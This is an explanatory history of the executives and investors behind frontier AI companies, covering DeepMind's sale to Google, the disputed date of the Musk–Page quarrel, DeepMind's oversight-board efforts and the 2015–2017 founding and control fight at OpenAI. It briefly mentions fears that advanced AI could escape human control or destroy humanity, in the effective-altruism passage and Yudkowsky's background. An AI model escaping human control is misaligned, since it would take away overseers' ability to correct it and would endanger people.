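# The Executives Who Lead the AI Race: Musk, Thiel, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Others in Journalism and History

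## The people, the companies and the main accounts of them

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few founders, executives and investors run or finance them. OpenAI brought the technology to a mass public when it launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta (the owner of Facebook) makes Muse. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now includes xAI, which makes Grok. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with these companies from China. The model makers' suppliers include Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out data centres full of them.

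Eleven people recur in nearly every history of these companies, and most of them had dealings with one another long before ChatGPT.

| Person | Company and role, December 2026 | One earlier tie |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX: chief executive | Founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (data software for armies, police and intelligence services): co-founder and chairman | Merged his payments company with Musk's to form PayPal |
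| Sam Altman | OpenAI: chief executive | Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and later sued him |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic: chief executive | Worked at Altman's OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind: chair; Alphabet: chief scientist; Isomorphic Labs (drug discovery): head | Took early investment from Thiel for DeepMind |
| Larry Page | Alphabet (Google's parent company): director | Ran Google when it bought Hassabis's DeepMind |
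| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence: chief executive | Was chief scientist at Altman's OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI: president | Founded OpenAI with Sutskever, Musk and Altman |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft: chairman and chief executive | Microsoft became a partner of Altman's OpenAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta: chief executive | Took early investment from Thiel for Facebook |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia: founder and chief executive | Nvidia put $5 billion into Sutskever's company |

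Many of these ties go back to PayPal, DeepMind or OpenAI. In 1998 Thiel co-founded a payments company, which merged with Musk's X.com and became PayPal. eBay bought it in 2002 for about $1.5 billion in shares. Antena 3's *Cine este Peter Thiel, miliardarul din spatele Palantir* says the sale gave Thiel the starting capital for much larger investments, including $500,000 in Facebook. It also traces the "PayPal Mafia", former colleagues who went on to found or finance other companies. Thiel does not run a company that trains leading AI models. finanzen.at's *Palantir Billionaire Peter Thiel Has 42% of His Portfolio* (2026) lists him as Palantir's chairman and as an investor with large holdings in Amazon and in a power company.

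Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, now leads Microsoft's AI division. Larry Page was Google's chief executive at the time, in a second term that Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) dates from 2011 to 2015. He has held no executive office there for years, but Alphabet (2026) nominated him again as a director. Most books and articles call Hassabis DeepMind's chief executive, which stopped being true in August 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a colleague of 13 years, who reports to Pichai.

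OpenAI produced the most rivals. Five of the eleven people in the table helped to found it or worked there, and three of the five now run a competitor. Altman and Brockman started OpenAI in December 2015 with Musk, Sutskever, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba and others, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son Sam Altman y Greg Brockman, fundadores y creadores de ChatGPT* (2026). Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, from 2014 to 2019. Brockman was an engineer and one of the first employees of the payments company Stripe. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 with six other former employees, including his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, according to The Week's *Who's who in the world of AI?*. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

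### AGI, compute and scaling

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly belong in that group, Meta and SpaceX compete for a place in it, and Palantir falls outside it. Microsoft is harder to classify. NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026) reported that at a company event in November 2026, Nadella presented Microsoft's own models for coding and cybersecurity and, in the same message, welcomed OpenAI's newest model to Microsoft's platform.

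Several of these companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The press uses the term loosely. A report that Euronext carried describes AGI as a state in which computers "in essence become as smart as humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* defines it more strictly, as a system that outperforms people in several fields and can also improve its own code. These differences explain some apparent contradictions among the executives. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand". About a month later, Huang responded to a new OpenAI model by declaring that "AGI has arrived", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*. The two men may well agree about what the models can do and disagree only about what counts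 as AGI. Superintelligence, the word in the name of Sutskever's company, means AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. Altman used similar language in December 2026, when he predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by feeding it text, images and other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its predictions improve. Training uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and each answer to a user afterwards takes more chip time. The chips, data centres and electricity needed for this are usually called compute. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao adds inputs that the term leaves out, including water and the badly paid workers, many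 of them in poorer countries, who clean the data.

Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more compute and data. It was a bet before it became an industry, and the bet had a formula. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next word. The loss fell along a smooth curve, roughly

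L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute, provided that the size of the model and the amount of data grew in step. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. To halve it on the same curve would take about a million times the compute. That sounds like a poor bargain, but small falls in the loss turned out to bring large gains in what the models could do, and the smoothness of the curve let a company estimate in advance what a bigger training run would buy.

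*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses a book by the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, who portrays Altman as having unshakable faith in scaling and Hassabis as having doubted the scaling laws on which Altman and Amodei built their early leads. This is one journalist's summary of another's portrait, but it identifies a real difference. A laboratory that trusted the scaling laws had more reason to seek billions of dollars than one that doubted them.

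### How scaling turns money and chips into power

If more compute reliably yields a better model, only companies that can pay for it can compete. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the next round of compute, and a company that misses a round falls behind. Hao concludes that only a handful of companies with global scale can take part.

The funding figures support her view. By April 2026 OpenAI had raised more than $122 billion within a year, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", independent laboratories founded by well-known researchers who had left the large companies. Together they raised $23 billion over two years, less than a fifth of what OpenAI raised in one. The largest technology companies spend still more. Forbes India's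 *Sam Altman*, from early 2026, gave an estimate of $500 billion for AI data centres and chips that year. By October the capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone came to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, though not all of that goes to AI.

Scaling also gives power to whoever sells the compute. Huang's Nvidia trains none of the best-known chatbots, but The Week relays a description of its hardware and software as central to nearly every major model programme. Nvidia can favour a customer with money, chips or both. Safe Superintelligence reached a reported $8 billion in funding after Nvidia put in $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company also gained access to Nvidia's new chip platform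 in July 2026.

Google invests in other AI companies, supplies them and competes with them. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and plans to add $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic's Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini. Google has also invested in Discovery Loop, a start-up of its former chief scientist Jeff Dean, and will provide its cloud computing. The article said this appeared to be circular financing, since part of the investment will return to Google as payment for cloud services.

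The companies also depend on investors, who can refuse to fund them, so executives whose plans need large sums of outside money have many people to satisfy. In late 2026 OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first wanted from its latest funding round, and it lowered its target to $20 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The round still valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

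Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, helps explain some motives that money and chips do not. Its followers began largely by comparing how many lives a given donation would save at different charities. Some then applied the same arithmetic to catastrophes. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. A person who accepts that calculation, and who thinks advanced AI might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, will rank AI risk among the most important problems. Critics answer that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to multiply by them. The movement has funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk, so it appears in the histories of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

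### The main accounts

Eight works supply most of what the public knows, or thinks it knows, about these people. In order of publication within each year, as far as the dates are clear, they are:

- Walter Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (September 2023), a biography for which Isaacson followed Musk for two years.
- Cade Metz and colleagues in the New York Times (December 2023), on the quarrels and fears among Musk, Page, Hassabis, Altman and others that set off the race.
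- Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by a Wall Street Journal reporter.
- Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), on OpenAI and on the people and places that supply its labour, data, energy and water.
- Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, on Hassabis and DeepMind, with more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis behind it.
- Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the New Yorker (April 2026), on Altman and whether he deserves trust, after an investigation of a year and a half.
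- Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (October 2026), on Amodei, Altman and Hassabis.
- Jill Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), a historian's account of how machines and their private owners came to take over parts of political life.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis get most of the attention. None of the eight works takes Huang or Nadella as its main subject, although Huang's company sells the chips and Nadella's rents out compute. A reader who knew the industry only through these works could easily underrate such suppliers and overrate the executives who give good interviews.

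That imbalance bears on the main question of how much power these eleven people hold over AI, and by what means. According to The Week, the personalities of individual chief executives will shape the course of AI as much as the technology does. *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Nadella said in June 2026 that AI should not end up under the control of a few powerful firms "eating up the economy". His concern is reasonable, though Microsoft is one of the few firms that could fit that description.

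Job titles are a poor guide to who holds power. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India, and the company's board dismissed him in November 2023, yet he was back within five days. Page has no day-to-day role in running Alphabet, but a founder with enough votes can have power without one. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down, but it is far from obvious that any of them could bring that about alone. Power might come from control rights (legal powers to appoint or remove a company's leaders, or to veto its decisions), money, compute, the loyalty of staff, friends in government, or a talent for persuasion. Ordinary days seldom show which of these matters, because everyone involved wants roughly the same thing. Quarrels are better evidence because one person gets their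 way despite another's opposition.

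## Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the sale of DeepMind to Google

One of the first serious quarrels over who should control advanced AI concerned DeepMind, a small London company with no product. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had met Peter Thiel through a man who thought AI might well kill everyone, and Thiel led him to Elon Musk. In late 2013, Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Two years later, he helped found OpenAI to counter Google.

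### How Hassabis reached Thiel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. He at first wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. He later came to believe that a machine much cleverer than people would probably destroy them unless somebody first worked out how to give it suitable goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Thiel began donating in the mid-2000s and became one of the institute's largest donors, giving more than $1 million in total. He also supported its conference, the Singularity Summit, at a time when many university researchers found talk of AGI faintly embarrassing. Hagey, in her work on Altman and his circle, treats Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky as one of the origins of the AI race.

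In 2010 Hassabis, then 34, and two colleagues, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for an investor for a company that would build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the New York Times history of the AI race, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis told the Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and he himself had once been the second-best player in the world under 14. At a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco house, he saw a chessboard and used it to start a conversation. By his own later account, he remarked that chess stays interesting because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited him back to talk business.

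Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investor. The chess story comes mainly from Hassabis. Yudkowsky's introduction probably mattered at least as much, since investors rarely promise more than a million pounds to a stranger because of a clever remark about bishops. Yudkowsky acted as a broker between people who had no direct tie to each other, and unintentionally helped to finance the kind of work he would spend the next 15 years trying to stop.

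Thiel later turned against Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gizmodo quotes recordings of a lecture in which Thiel argued that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate activist] or Eliezer".

### Musk, Mars and $5 million

Hassabis and Musk met in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's firm, which had invested in both SpaceX and DeepMind. Hassabis arranged a tour of SpaceX's rocket factory, and the two men talked over lunch in the canteen. Musk said that a colony on Mars could save humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines might follow the colonists there.

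Musk had not thought of that. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Isaacson's (2023) biography of him, he sat silent for almost a minute and then decided that Hassabis might be right. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor what it was doing. The two accounts differ on which disasters Musk had in mind. Metz and colleagues mention overpopulation, while Isaacson lists a world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation. They agree on the main points, and Hassabis gave interviews for both.

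Hassabis was warning Musk about the technology he himself was trying to build, and the warning brought in money. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, because AI would bring huge benefits and the aim should be to reduce the dangers, not halt the work. This view rests on an argument that nearly every founder in this history has used in some form, which is that someone will build AGI anyway, so it had better be people who understand the risk. The argument assumes that AGI would arrive just as soon without them, or not much later, and that the careful people would still be in charge when it did. DeepMind's founders had reason to doubt the second assumption within about two years.

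Musk's investment gave him information about DeepMind but little else. A small shareholder can ask questions but usually cannot stop a sale that the founders and other owners want. Musk normally refused to invest in companies he did not run, but he made an exception for DeepMind. He may have helped to find the buyer. Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive and a friend of more than ten years at whose house he often slept. Page also saw a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing old Atari games, which it had learned to do by itself, and he wanted the company.

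### Why DeepMind sold, and to whom

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against misuse of its technology. An auction in late 2012 changed his mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, had published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The network was an early relative of the models behind today's chatbots. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three researchers $12 million. Hinton took advice and decided to auction the group instead.

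Four companies bid for Hinton's three-person group, including DeepMind, which dropped out early. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton's group stopped the auction and chose Google, although the bids were still rising. Google had agreed to pay almost 20 times as much for three people as Thiel had first invested in the whole of DeepMind. A start-up funded by venture capital could not compete with such offers for long, and Hassabis concluded that he had to sell.

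Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money for themselves but refused these conditions. Google accepted them, and the deal became public in January 2014. Metz and colleagues report that Google offered $650 million, whereas Fortune (2023) puts the price at $500 million. Google did not disclose the price at the time, so neither figure is official.

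If this version is right, the founders gave up some of their own money for safety, which is evidence that they meant what they said. This version also flatters them most. Three unnamed people told the reporters about the two companies' interest, and the article includes no response from Zuckerberg about the refusal. Google had other attractions, above all its computers and salaries.

Musk heard about the planned sale at the end of 2013 and tried to prevent it. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal and a partner in Thiel's firm, began raising money for their own bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson. Hassabis sold to Google anyway. None of the accounts records how much Musk and Nosek could have offered or what Hassabis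 said in reply, so it is hard to judge whether their bid could have succeeded.

### One quarrel with two dates

Writers usually attribute Musk's strong opposition to Page to a quarrel at a party in Napa Valley, California, where Page accused Musk of favouring his own species over intelligent machines. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, a few months before the sale, but Metz and colleagues place it at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, a year and a half after the sale.

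The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, witnessed the debate and published his account six years before either of them. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls having dinner with Page on 18 July 2015 at a Napa party given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. By his account, Page and Musk began a long debate about AI later that night, and a growing circle of guests listened. Page argued that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how he could be so sure that such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page called him a "specieist" several times.

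In February 2024 Musk's lawyers gave the earlier date in the *Complaint* (2024) that began the first of his lawsuits against OpenAI.

| Account | Date and place | Page's word for Musk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 18 July 2015, party in Napa Valley | "specieist" | Was present |
| Isaacson | 2013, birthday party in Napa Valley | "specist" | Two years of access to Musk |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015, birthday party in Napa Valley | "specieist" | More than 80 interviews, two of them with guests |
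| *Complaint* | 2013, no place given | "specist" | Musk's side in a lawsuit |

The four accounts very probably describe one event, and 2015 is very probably the right year. All four give the same subject and the same unusual insult, and all but the *Complaint* also give the same valley and host. Two call it a birthday party. Tegmark was there, gives an exact day, and wrote his account about two years later, when there was no lawsuit over it. He could be one of the two guests who spoke to the New York Times, so the two accounts that give 2015 may not be fully independent. The support for 2013 is even weaker, because the *Complaint*'s description of the exchange follows Isaacson's almost word for word, including the spelling, and Fortune took its date from his book.

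Page's behaviour also fits the later date better. At the TED conference in March 2014, two months after the sale, he praised Musk's plan to settle Mars as "a worthy goal". Such praise would be surprising if Page had just fallen out with Musk and then seen him try to stop the acquisition.

The one decent argument that Musk and Page quarreled twice is that, according to Isaacson, Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively during late-night talks at Page's house, and Page brushed them aside. They could well have argued in 2013 and again in 2015, and Isaacson could have moved the best lines to the earlier argument, or Musk could have misremembered when they were said. Even then, the famous scene would have taken place in 2015.

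The date matters because writers use the quarrel to explain what Musk did next. In accounts that put the party in 2013, Page reveals that he would not mind if machines replaced people, and Musk is horrified and tries to keep DeepMind away from him. Fortune tells it in that order and has Musk approach Hassabis "shortly after" the fight. If the party took place in 2015, the quarrel cannot explain anything Musk did in 2013 or help us tell what his motive was. He may still have acted out of fear, because of the earlier talks at Page's house, but he may also have wanted to own a promising company in which he had already invested, or disliked seeing a rival get it.

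Musk later traced OpenAI's origins to that one word, on his first day of testimony in the OpenAI trial in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as AI survived.

The emails in Musk's own *Complaint* are evidence against this. Altman wrote to him on 25 May 2015 to suggest an AI project, arguing that someone other than Google should develop AI first. On 24 June, more than three weeks before the party, Altman sent a detailed plan for a laboratory, and Musk answered, "Agree on all." If the quarrel took place in 2013 instead, nothing came of it for two years. OpenAI does not exist because of an insult, whichever date is right. The quarrel may have hardened Musk's resolve, since he did not tell Brockman that he would commit funding until November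 2015, but the dates don't support a much stronger claim.

The same emails weaken the New York Times version, although it gives a better date. Metz and colleagues write that OpenAI came out of a dinner a few weeks after the party, where Musk, Altman and several researchers talked. Musk and Altman had already agreed on the outline of OpenAI by then.

Page has let others tell the story, and none of these accounts quotes a response from him. The fairest statement of his position comes from Tegmark, who liked Page but disagreed with him. In Tegmark's account, Page believed that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and worried that fear of AI would delay this future and that the military might take over the technology. These views don't amount to being content to see everyone die, though someone who values digital minds as much as human ones has less reason to object if they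 replace us. Musk described Page's view in court as a plaintiff, and it helped his case if Page sounded monstrous.

It is also unclear whether Musk or Page ended the friendship. Musk called the insult "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues write that the pair stopped speaking soon after the party. Yet both attended a meeting four weeks later. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google to OpenAI, and Fortune had given the same explanation in 2023. Page seems to have been more upset about losing Sutskever than about the argument.

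### The oversight board at SpaceX

That meeting was the first session of the board that DeepMind's founders had demanded as a condition of the sale. It took place on 14 August 2015, about 19 months after the deal, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. According to Isaacson, the board never met again.

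Musk concluded that the board was worthless. His lawyers went further in the *Complaint*, calling it a façade meant to slow down regulation, and cited the timing as evidence. In April 2015 Hassabis contacted Musk because he had heard that Musk was drafting a letter asking the US government to regulate AI. Five days later Hassabis announced the board's first meeting. The timing is suggestive, but DeepMind's founders had insisted on such a board before Musk began drafting his letter, and Zuckerberg had lost DeepMind partly by refusing one. A simpler explanation is that Google had delayed keeping an awkward promise and Hassabis wanted it kept.

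When Musk hosted the meeting, he had already agreed to Altman's plan for a laboratory to compete with Google. He was therefore supposed to oversee DeepMind's most sensitive work while preparing a rival to it. Hoffman later joined the rival's board. Google had a fair reason not to call the group together again, though it may have had others.

The board hardly met the founders' condition. They had asked for independent technologists and ethicists, but the members included the chief executive and the chairman of the company it was supposed to check, and none of the accounts mentions any power to block a decision. Isaacson's order of events is also misleading here. He writes that Musk, disappointed by the board, began a series of dinners on AI safety and then went to see President Obama in May 2015, but the board did not meet until August.

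### Project Mario

Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google had announced that it would reorganise itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. Google would become one subsidiary among several, each with its own chief executive. Another would be a medical research company, and DeepMind's founders saw a chance for DeepMind to become a separate subsidiary too, with its own legal structure and directors whom Google did not control.

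Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, describes this attempt, which was called Project Mario. Its central proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders. Unlike the group that met at SpaceX, this board would have had control rights. A majority would have taken five votes, so either company would have needed at least two of the outsiders to outvote the other. The outsiders would therefore have decided any real dispute, which would have made the method of choosing them the most important clause in the agreement.

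Alphabet never granted them. The talks went on for years until Google ended them in 2021. DeepMind's founders had been in a strong position in 2013, when two large companies were bidding for DeepMind and they could refuse both. After the sale, Alphabet owned DeepMind, which depended more each year on its parent's money and chips. By the late 2010s it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the computers with them, and a new laboratory would have needed a backer rich enough to replace Google.

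This history comes mostly from DeepMind's side. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow, notes that besides Hassabis he interviewed professional rivals, business partners and an estranged co-founder. Those interviews are a useful check on Hassabis's memory, but less useful for learning how Alphabet's leaders saw the matter. Alphabet's leaders had a reasonable case, because they had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and were covering its losses while its founders were asking them to give up control of it.

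### Thiel and Altman

While DeepMind was looking for a buyer, Thiel was also backing Altman. In 2012 Altman sold his first company, Loopt, which made an app for sharing your location with friends, for about $43 million, a modest result after seven years. He then started a venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, with his brother Jack and raised about $21 million, much of it from Thiel.

Such a fund invests other people's money, and the manager keeps a share of any profit. Thiel's backing therefore let Altman buy into far more companies than he could have afforded alone. Many of them had come through Y Combinator, where Altman worked part-time and became president in 2014. Thiel joined Y Combinator as a part-time partner in 2015, and that December OpenAI named him among its financial backers. He had already supported Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, and he did not run any of the three organizations.

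Thiel's help to Altman is easy to exaggerate. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, had admired Altman since 2005 and chose him as his successor, and Altman would have known most of Silicon Valley's investors without Hydrazine. The fund gave him money and a reason to keep meeting founders. When Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015, he could offer Y Combinator as the new laboratory's first home.

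## The founding of OpenAI and the 2017 fight over who would control it

The best evidence about OpenAI's early years comes from its founders' own emails, text messages and notes. OpenAI published some of them in 2024 to answer Musk's accusations, and his lawsuit brought out many more before a jury sided with Altman in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Most of the writers did not expect strangers to read them, so they are more reliable than interviews given ten years later. But each side's lawyers chose what to present, some passages are still secret, and the founders discussed many of the hardest questions by phone.

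### A Manhattan Project for AI

In an email on 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore wanted "someone other than Google" to do it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to hire many of the 50 or so best researchers, give the technology to the world through a nonprofit, and pay the staff as a successful start-up would. The comparison was strange for a plan to share a technology with everyone, because the original Manhattan Project worked in secret and built an atomic bomb for one government.

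Under the detailed plan that Musk accepted in June, five people would govern the laboratory: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The technology would be used for "the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it was not obvious. By November Altman had changed this to a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders.

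Musk did not much like the legal form and replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) treats this as early proof that he never insisted on a charity. That is partly fair, but his email was short and mostly about staff pay and independence from Y Combinator, and he then funded a charity for about two years.

### The billion dollars

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

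On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced that its funders had committed $1 billion. It named the funders as Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, Amazon's cloud business, the Indian technology company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. It did not say how much each had committed, and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

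Most of the announced $1 billion never came. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Musk gave about $38 million of that, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the text of a ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, until he stopped, and paid $12.7 million for office space. His gifts came to less than 4% of the announced billion but more than a quarter of the donations OpenAI received. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

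Musk's promise to fill the gap had no condition or end date, so OpenAI can fairly say that he broke it. But according to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash, and that people named on the website had given nothing. The 70% figure may have been right at the time if the other donors gave most of their money later. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported his testimony that $38 million was his contribution "in strict monetary terms", a figure that leaves out his name and his help with hiring.

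The founders privately worked with a much smaller sum. In a February 2016 email reproduced by Tech Emails, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. Musk's quarterly payments matched that rate until they stopped.

### Hiring Sutskever

The announced $1 billion helped OpenAI recruit, even though most of it never arrived. Google had offered Sutskever $6 million a year, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team and was cornering people at a conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word.

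The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked everyone to promise to ignore other offers. Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. These people gave up a lot of money to join a charity, which is decent evidence that they believed in it. Brockman also received a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which Musk learned of only when he asked in 2017, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The stake gave Brockman a financial tie to Altman before he had to choose between Altman and Musk.

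Musk's main fear was still DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Brockman that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for this description. At the time, Hassabis was trying to get DeepMind a board that Google did not control.

### Why a charity seemed too poor

In 2017 OpenAI was training software to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and the work kept requiring more computers. Sutskever explained the problem to Musk in June. Having more chips had once given a laboratory only the modest advantage of running more experiments at the same time. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so the laboratory with the most chips could now run experiments that others could not.

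In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, an AI group then separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000, which would cost at most $18 million over the next year, and he expected spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Ten billion dollars was about 75 times what donors gave OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, though OpenAI has since raised more than $120 billion in a single year.

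Musk accepted the reasoning. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and carried messages between him and OpenAI. Brockman told her Musk had said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step. None of the four founders seems to have objected to a company on principle, but they disagreed about who would run it.

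### Musk's terms

Musk wanted more than half the shares, the job of chief executive and, at first, a majority of the board. Zilis and Brockman described him in texts on 4 September as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60%. OpenAI calls this a demand for "absolute control".

Musk's own proposal, which he emailed to Sutskever on 13 September, was milder. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or, more probably, 16 members. On a 16-member board, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported that he told the jury much the same.

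The rule for new directors was a weak point in the proposal. Each major new investor would add a seat to the board, but all except one of the existing directors had to approve the person who filled it. Any two directors could therefore block a candidate, and Musk would have appointed four. He could have kept his majority by repeatedly rejecting candidates, though this would have annoyed his investors. The rule also stopped him from packing the board with friends, but it set no date by which he had to give up control.

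Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. An exchange from the time partly supports Altman's account. On 28 August Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, a firm guarantee that no single person would keep absolute control of AGI. They wanted power shared after two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to go and start a company. His proposal two weeks later relied on a growing board and had no deadline.

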